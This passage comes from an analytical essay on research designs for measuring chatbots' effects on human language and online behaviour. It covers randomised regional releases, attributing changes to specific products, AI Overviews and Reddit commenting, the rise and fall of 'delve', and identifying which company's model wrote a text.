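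The trial detected no indirect effect, as patients without access received similar treatment whether or not their physician also saw patients with access. But only half of an exposed physician's patients had access, and 17 per cent of those used the chatbot, so only about 8.5 per cent of the physician's patients had used it. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the rate of exposure in their trial, which is far below exposure to ChatGPT today.

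For language, the hardest requirement would be keeping the communities separate. People in a town without access would still hear podcasts and read websites from towns that have it, which would make the estimated total effect too small. The number of towns would matter more than the number of people. If the frequency of a word varied between towns with a standard deviation of 10 log points, a comparison of 10 towns with 10 others could reliably detect only effects of about 13 log points or more, which is larger than the average rise of the 36 favoured words in podcasts. With 50 towns on each side, the threshold would fall to about 6 log points.

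### Releasing a product region by region

A company that will not withhold a product permanently could release it region by region in random order. If 10 of 40 regions get the product each quarter, 30 serve as controls in the first quarter, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. None remain in the fourth, so the design can measure effects over at most nine months. Change.org also released its petition tool in stages, but the order was not random and there was one main control country.

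The analysis must use as controls only regions that are still waiting for the release. Suppose the release raises a word's frequency by a further 10 log points in each quarter of access. If researchers compare a region in its first quarter of access with one in its second, the word's frequency rises by 10 log points in both, so the estimated effect is zero.

Only the company that makes a chatbot could easily run such a trial across regions, because it controls access and knows who uses the product. A government could require one as a condition of release. Academics can run smaller trials where an institution controls access, as in the hospital. It is unclear whether any AI company has reported a saturation trial or a randomised regional release designed to measure effects on language.

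It is also too late to withhold ChatGPT itself, but a company could still randomise new features or which words its chatbot uses most. If the chatbot used one of two equally suitable synonyms more often in some regions and the other more often elsewhere, researchers could track both words in local speech, including among people who never use the chatbot. This would extend the picture game to a whole society, and it would raise a question of consent, since the method works best when people do not notice it.

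## Attributing a change to one product

Without a randomised release, researchers have to use indirect evidence to work out which product caused a change. A break in the data at the end of 2022 could come from ChatGPT, but a later one could just as well come from a rival chatbot, AI built into other software, or something unrelated to AI.

### What counts as the treatment

"The release of ChatGPT" can mean at least three treatments, each with its own counterfactual. If the treatment is the model GPT-3.5, the counterfactual is ChatGPT running on a different model. If it is the product, the counterfactual is a world without ChatGPT but with whatever chatbots other companies would have released. If it is the start of mass chatbot use, the counterfactual is a world in which nobody has a chatbot.

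The choice can change the answer a lot. Suppose that a forum's posts fall from 100 to 75 because people switch to ChatGPT, and that half of those lost posts would have been lost to a rival chatbot if ChatGPT did not exist. The effect of mass chatbot use is then a loss of 25 posts, but the effect of ChatGPT itself is a loss of only 12.5, because the forum would have had 87.5 posts without it.

The right definition depends on the outcome. A programmer can take a question about Python to any capable chatbot, so the fall in posts on Stack Overflow is best described as an effect of the mass chatbot use that ChatGPT started. People's use of *delve* depends much more on the model, and it would probably not have risen if ChatGPT had launched with a model that rarely used the word.

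"AI" is usually too broad a treatment, because different products can have opposite effects. ChatGPT seems to have reduced posting on Stack Overflow, while Zhang and colleagues report that Google's AI Overviews increased commenting on Reddit.

### How much a date can show

A break at a particular date is good evidence for a cause only if little else happened around then. A study of the years since 2022 may include any of these events:

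| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | The US Federal Reserve starts raising interest rates |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 |
| Winter 2022–23 | American technology companies lay off staff; Stack Overflow bans answers written by ChatGPT |
| May 2023 | Google begins an opt-in test of AI answers in its search results |
| By June 2023 | OpenAI offers GPT-4 alongside GPT-3.5 |
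| July–August 2023 | Google's Bard reaches the EU; Baidu opens Ernie Bot to the Chinese public |
| February–March 2024 | Google licenses Reddit's content and changes its search ranking in Reddit's favour; Reddit lists its shares |
| March–April 2024 | Researchers publish lists of words typical of ChatGPT |
| 13–14 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o; Google launches AI Overviews in the United States |
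| 15 August 2024 | AI Overviews reach six more countries |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 (7 August); Google launches its conversational AI Mode worldwide (21 August) |
| September–November 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek release five models in under two months |

The long Reddit comparison by Ibrahim and Zaki, for example, contains most of the events from 2024 and 2025.

Model releases are now so frequent that a change coinciding with one is weak evidence that the release caused it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected writing from 34 models by 11 companies, and 24 of those models came out in the first ten months of 2026. If 24 releases were scattered at random over that period, about two thirds of all dates would fall within a week of at least one of them, compared with fewer than 3 per cent for a single release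 in 18 months.

Even for ChatGPT, the estimated change doesn't peak at the launch date. When Yakura and colleagues moved the assumed release date through their podcast data, the average change in slope for the 36 favoured words was 0.033 at the true date but 0.042 at September 2023, the highest of any month. Gradual uptake of ChatGPT would explain this, since few people used it in the first months. But so would another influence that began in 2023, such as GPT-4 or the spread of AI into other software.

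### Google's AI Overviews and Reddit

A later release can still be studied on its own if some units were shielded from that product but not from earlier ones. For example, Google's rule against citing adult content in AI Overviews shielded Reddit's adult communities, which still appeared in ordinary search results and whose members could use ChatGPT like anyone else. Comparing these communities with Reddit's other communities should remove most of ChatGPT's influence and leave the effect of AI Overviews.

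The comparison covers 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025. Zhang and colleagues count August 2024 as the start of treatment, although AI Overviews launched in the United States in May. Using May instead lowers the estimated rise in comments from 12.0 to 10.1 per cent. Both estimates depend on the assumption that ChatGPT's continued growth affected the two kinds of community equally. If ChatGPT drew more people away from the ordinary communities, perhaps because chatbots tend to refuse sexual requests, the true effect of AI Overviews is larger than estimated.

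Zhang and colleagues also used a language model to sort communities by whether readers could get most of a community's value just by reading its posts. AI Overviews added about 8 comments a day per community where reading was enough, as with factual questions, and about 18 in communities built on discussion and personal experience. This fits the idea that a short summary can answer a factual question but makes people curious about a discussion.

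The launch of AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions on the search page, was a further test. Google also excludes adult content from AI Mode, so the same control group could be used. The extra gain of about 10 comments a day in the discussion communities disappeared after the worldwide launch, and by November 2025 the overall effect of AI search on commenting was no longer distinguishable from zero.

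Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to AI Mode because the effect held steady until July and then fell. The date is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 two weeks earlier, and a better chatbot could also have drawn people away from discussions. Americans had also been getting access to AI Mode since May, but no decline appeared in those months. Britain's age checks, which Reddit introduced on 25 July 2025, are a less likely explanation because they should have reduced activity in the adult communities and so widened the gap instead of closing it.

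### Words as a fingerprint

When no group was shielded from a product, the particular words that spread can still provide evidence of its effect. If a model adds an unusual set of words to text, and the same words then spread among people, a general change in topics or speakers becomes a less likely explanation. Yakura and colleagues measured how editing by successive OpenAI models changed the odds that a scientific abstract contained *delve*. The odds ratio in the table is the odds that an edited abstract contains the word, divided by the odds for the original. The last column assumes, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 originals contains it.

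| Model | Release of the version tested | Odds ratio for *delve* | Edited abstracts with *delve* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | November 2023 | 380:1 | 27.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | April 2024 | 100:1 | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 40:1 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.7:1 | 0.07% |

GPT-5 thus removes *delve* slightly more often than it adds it, and it no longer overuses most of the other typical words either.

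The fingerprint identifies a family of models rather than a specific product. Any program that runs on GPT-3.5 would add *delve* at the same rate, even if its users had never opened ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues tested only OpenAI's models, so their scores cannot show whether early rivals favoured the same words. *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024) assumed that other models' preferences were similar but not identical. The case for attributing the change to ChatGPT rather than its early rivals therefore depends mostly on its much larger number of users.

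A word can also spread in writing without spreading in speech. *Underscore* has one of the highest GPT scores, and it was the most frequent of the AI-associated words that *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) tracked in full papers. But in science and technology podcasts, it became rarer relative to its synthetic control.

### The fall of *delve*

The rise of *delve* in podcasts reversed after the middle of 2024. By the last six months of data, November 2025 to April 2026, the gap between the word and its synthetic control was negative in every category:

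| Podcasts | Gap in months 13–18 | Gap in last six months | 95% interval for last six months | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% | −35% to +8% | 0.248 |
| Education | +32% | −11% | −40% to +31% | 0.485 |
| Business | +31% | −30% | −50% to +3% | 0.069 |
| Sports | −7% | −38% | −68% to +13% | 0.208 |
| All episodes | +9% | −35% | −57% to −7% | 0.050 |

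The evidence that *delve* declined is stronger than the evidence that it fell below its expected level. In science and technology podcasts, the interval for the earlier period (+22 to +63 per cent) does not overlap with the interval for the later period. But the later interval excludes zero only in the estimate for all episodes, and even that interval would include zero after a correction for testing five series. The synthetic control also has to predict more than three years past the data it was fitted to.

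One explanation for the fall is that the models changed, so people encountered the word less often. Another is that people learned to recognise *delve* as a sign of AI writing and avoided it. Yakura and colleagues think both contributed.

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, argue that academic writers began avoiding words known to be typical of ChatGPT. They counted words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million preprints from 2018 to 2024. *Delve*, *intricate* and several other such words began to fall in April 2024, just after two widely cited papers had drawn attention to them. A report by Leiter and colleagues had attributed the fall to GPT-4o, but OpenAI released that model only in mid-May, and its effect on abstracts would have come later still because papers take time to write. *Significant*, which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. Geng and Trotta had pointed it out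 in April too, but their paper received less attention, and such a common word does not make readers suspicious.

Their dates are evidence against GPT-4o as the cause, but not against every change of model. If GPT-4 resembled GPT-4-turbo, people who moved to it from GPT-3.5 before April 2024 would already have been getting *delve* less often. But that move would have been gradual, and would not obviously produce a turn in the month after the publicity.

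People can use AI to write and still avoid the words associated with it. When Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using *realm*, *pivotal*, *intricate* or *showcasing*, these words became rarer in its output but did not disappear. Writers can also delete such words themselves. A fall in the use of *delve* is therefore poor evidence that fewer people use chatbots.

The size of the fall in speech also suggests that speakers avoided *delve* to some extent. Even if GPT-5 had edited everything that people read and heard, they would have encountered the word only about 30 per cent less often than in human text, and GPT-5 edited a small part of that language at most. A change of models could therefore return *delve* to its expected level but could hardly push it 35 per cent below. However, the true fall may be much smaller than 35 per cent, which would make this argument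 much weaker.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

*Delve* is an unhelpful test case because the models dropped it and it also became notorious. Words for which only one of these is true would be more informative:

| | Few people know it as an AI word | Many people know it as an AI word |
|---|---|---|
| Models still favour it | No fall expected | Falls if people avoid it |
| Models have dropped it | Falls if people follow the current models | Falls under either explanation |

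In the podcasts, *boast*, *meticulous* and *showcase* have stayed above their synthetic controls while *delve* has fallen. GPT-5 overuses few of the old words, and if it dropped these three, their persistence is some evidence that speech does not simply follow the current model. The two papers from spring 2024 had named *meticulous* and *showcasing*, but podcast guests are less likely to have read those papers than to have seen a joke about *delve*. The three words may also have become habits that will fade later.

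The date on which *delve* fell below its expected level would help too. GPT-4o still favoured the word 40 to 1, so if *delve* was already below that level before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI's models cannot have caused the drop. To test avoidance directly, researchers could repeat the picture game, tell a random half of the participants afterwards that *mug* is typical of chatbots, and see whether that half stops saying it.

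### Korean marker words change with the models

The evidence that changing models had an effect is stronger in Korean abstracts. Lee found that the marker words of 2024 became less common by 2026 while others took their place. Writers avoiding the old markers could explain their decline, but avoidance alone would not make new ones common. The markers of the 2024 models also became less common in the English abstracts of the same articles in 2026.

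The turnover seems to follow generations of models rather than any one company. Lee generated abstracts with three OpenAI models, one Anthropic model and one model from a Korean developer. The Korean model, released in late 2024, produced the words that peaked that year. If models of the same age share vocabulary, marker words can help date the model behind a text but cannot show which company made it. This result is tentative because Lee used only one Korean model and one from Anthropic.

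### Telling companies' models apart in 2026

Whole texts contain far more information than single words, and current AI models are good at using it to identify which company's model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues showed models a story, news article or opinion piece and asked which AI had written it, without giving them a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for about 98 per cent or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. But they hardly ever named the exact version of a recent model. Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026.

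Texts by the other eight companies' models are much harder to attribute, and the best result was 35 per cent. The three models attributed at least 89 per cent of the texts by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most of those by xAI's Grok 4.7 to OpenAI. Desai and colleagues connect these errors with reports of distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. A style like Claude's could therefore spread through another company's product.

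Many of the features behind these judgements can't be heard, so they would be useless for studying podcasts or other speech. For example, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks, and OpenAI's models leave out the comma before the last item in a list.

Vocabulary alone separates companies less clearly. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six recent models and the human authors shared many of the words and word pairs most useful for identifying them, and differed mainly in how important each one was. A few of these words and word pairs were more distinctive, such as *compared* for Grok 4.1 Fast. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared models' explanations of statistics questions and found that Anthropic's models were as similar in wording to OpenAI's as OpenAI's were to each other (0.511 in both cases). But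 *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that word choice is central to telling apart even models from the same family, so small differences can be enough to classify a text.

Differences in the words that models favour may not be enough to show how much of a change in society each product caused. Suppose that model A makes one word 10 percentage points more common in the texts it edits and another 2 points more common, while model B does the reverse. If each edits 30 per cent of all texts, both words rise by 3.6 points, and a researcher can calculate the two shares from the two rises. If the measured rise of the first word is half a point too high, the calculation gives 35 per cent for A and 29 per cent for B, which is still close to the true shares.

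If the models are more alike, with model A adding 10 and 8 points to the two words and model B adding 8 and 10, the same half-point error gives 44 per cent for model A and 19 per cent for model B. Lee's placebo tests showed that the drift in a word's earlier trend can easily be half a point. Using more words would help only if their errors were not all in the same direction.

### Was the GPT-3.5 period a clean experiment?

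Yakura and colleagues describe the 18 months after ChatGPT's release as a rare window in which millions of people used a single dominant model with unusually distinctive preferences. This is fair compared with 2026, but the window was less uniform than they suggest. GPT-4 was available for at least the last year, and their own GPT score averages over GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo. The version of GPT-3.5-turbo they tested came out almost a year after ChatGPT, so the first users talked to a different model.

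This mixing matters little for *delve*. If GPT-4-turbo had edited a tenth of the abstracts and GPT-3.5-turbo the rest, the illustrative share containing the word would have been 25.7 per cent instead of 27.6. The window therefore isolates the combined effect of OpenAI's chat models reasonably well, but the effect of GPT-3.5 alone much less well. Publicity is a greater problem, because the main estimate averages December 2023 to May 2024, and people had begun to recognise typical ChatGPT words before that period ended. Some speakers may already have been avoiding *delve*, in which case 44 per cent would understate how far it would otherwise have spread.

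A study of a current release has a "before" period full of earlier models' output, so it can estimate only the effect of replacing one model with another. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) warns that excess-word estimates from 2024 do not describe the vocabulary of 2026 models, so the old word lists are of little use.

Researchers could still treat the words whose use changed most between the old model and the new one as the treated group, and words that both models use equally as controls. For the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5, they would look for a fall in people's use of *delve* rather than a rise. They would have to save samples of the old model's output before the company withdraws it, and choose the words before looking at what people say. A rival's release in the same month would still make it hard to attribute a change to one product, unless the two releases changed the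 models' use of different words, or some region or group had access to only one of the products.
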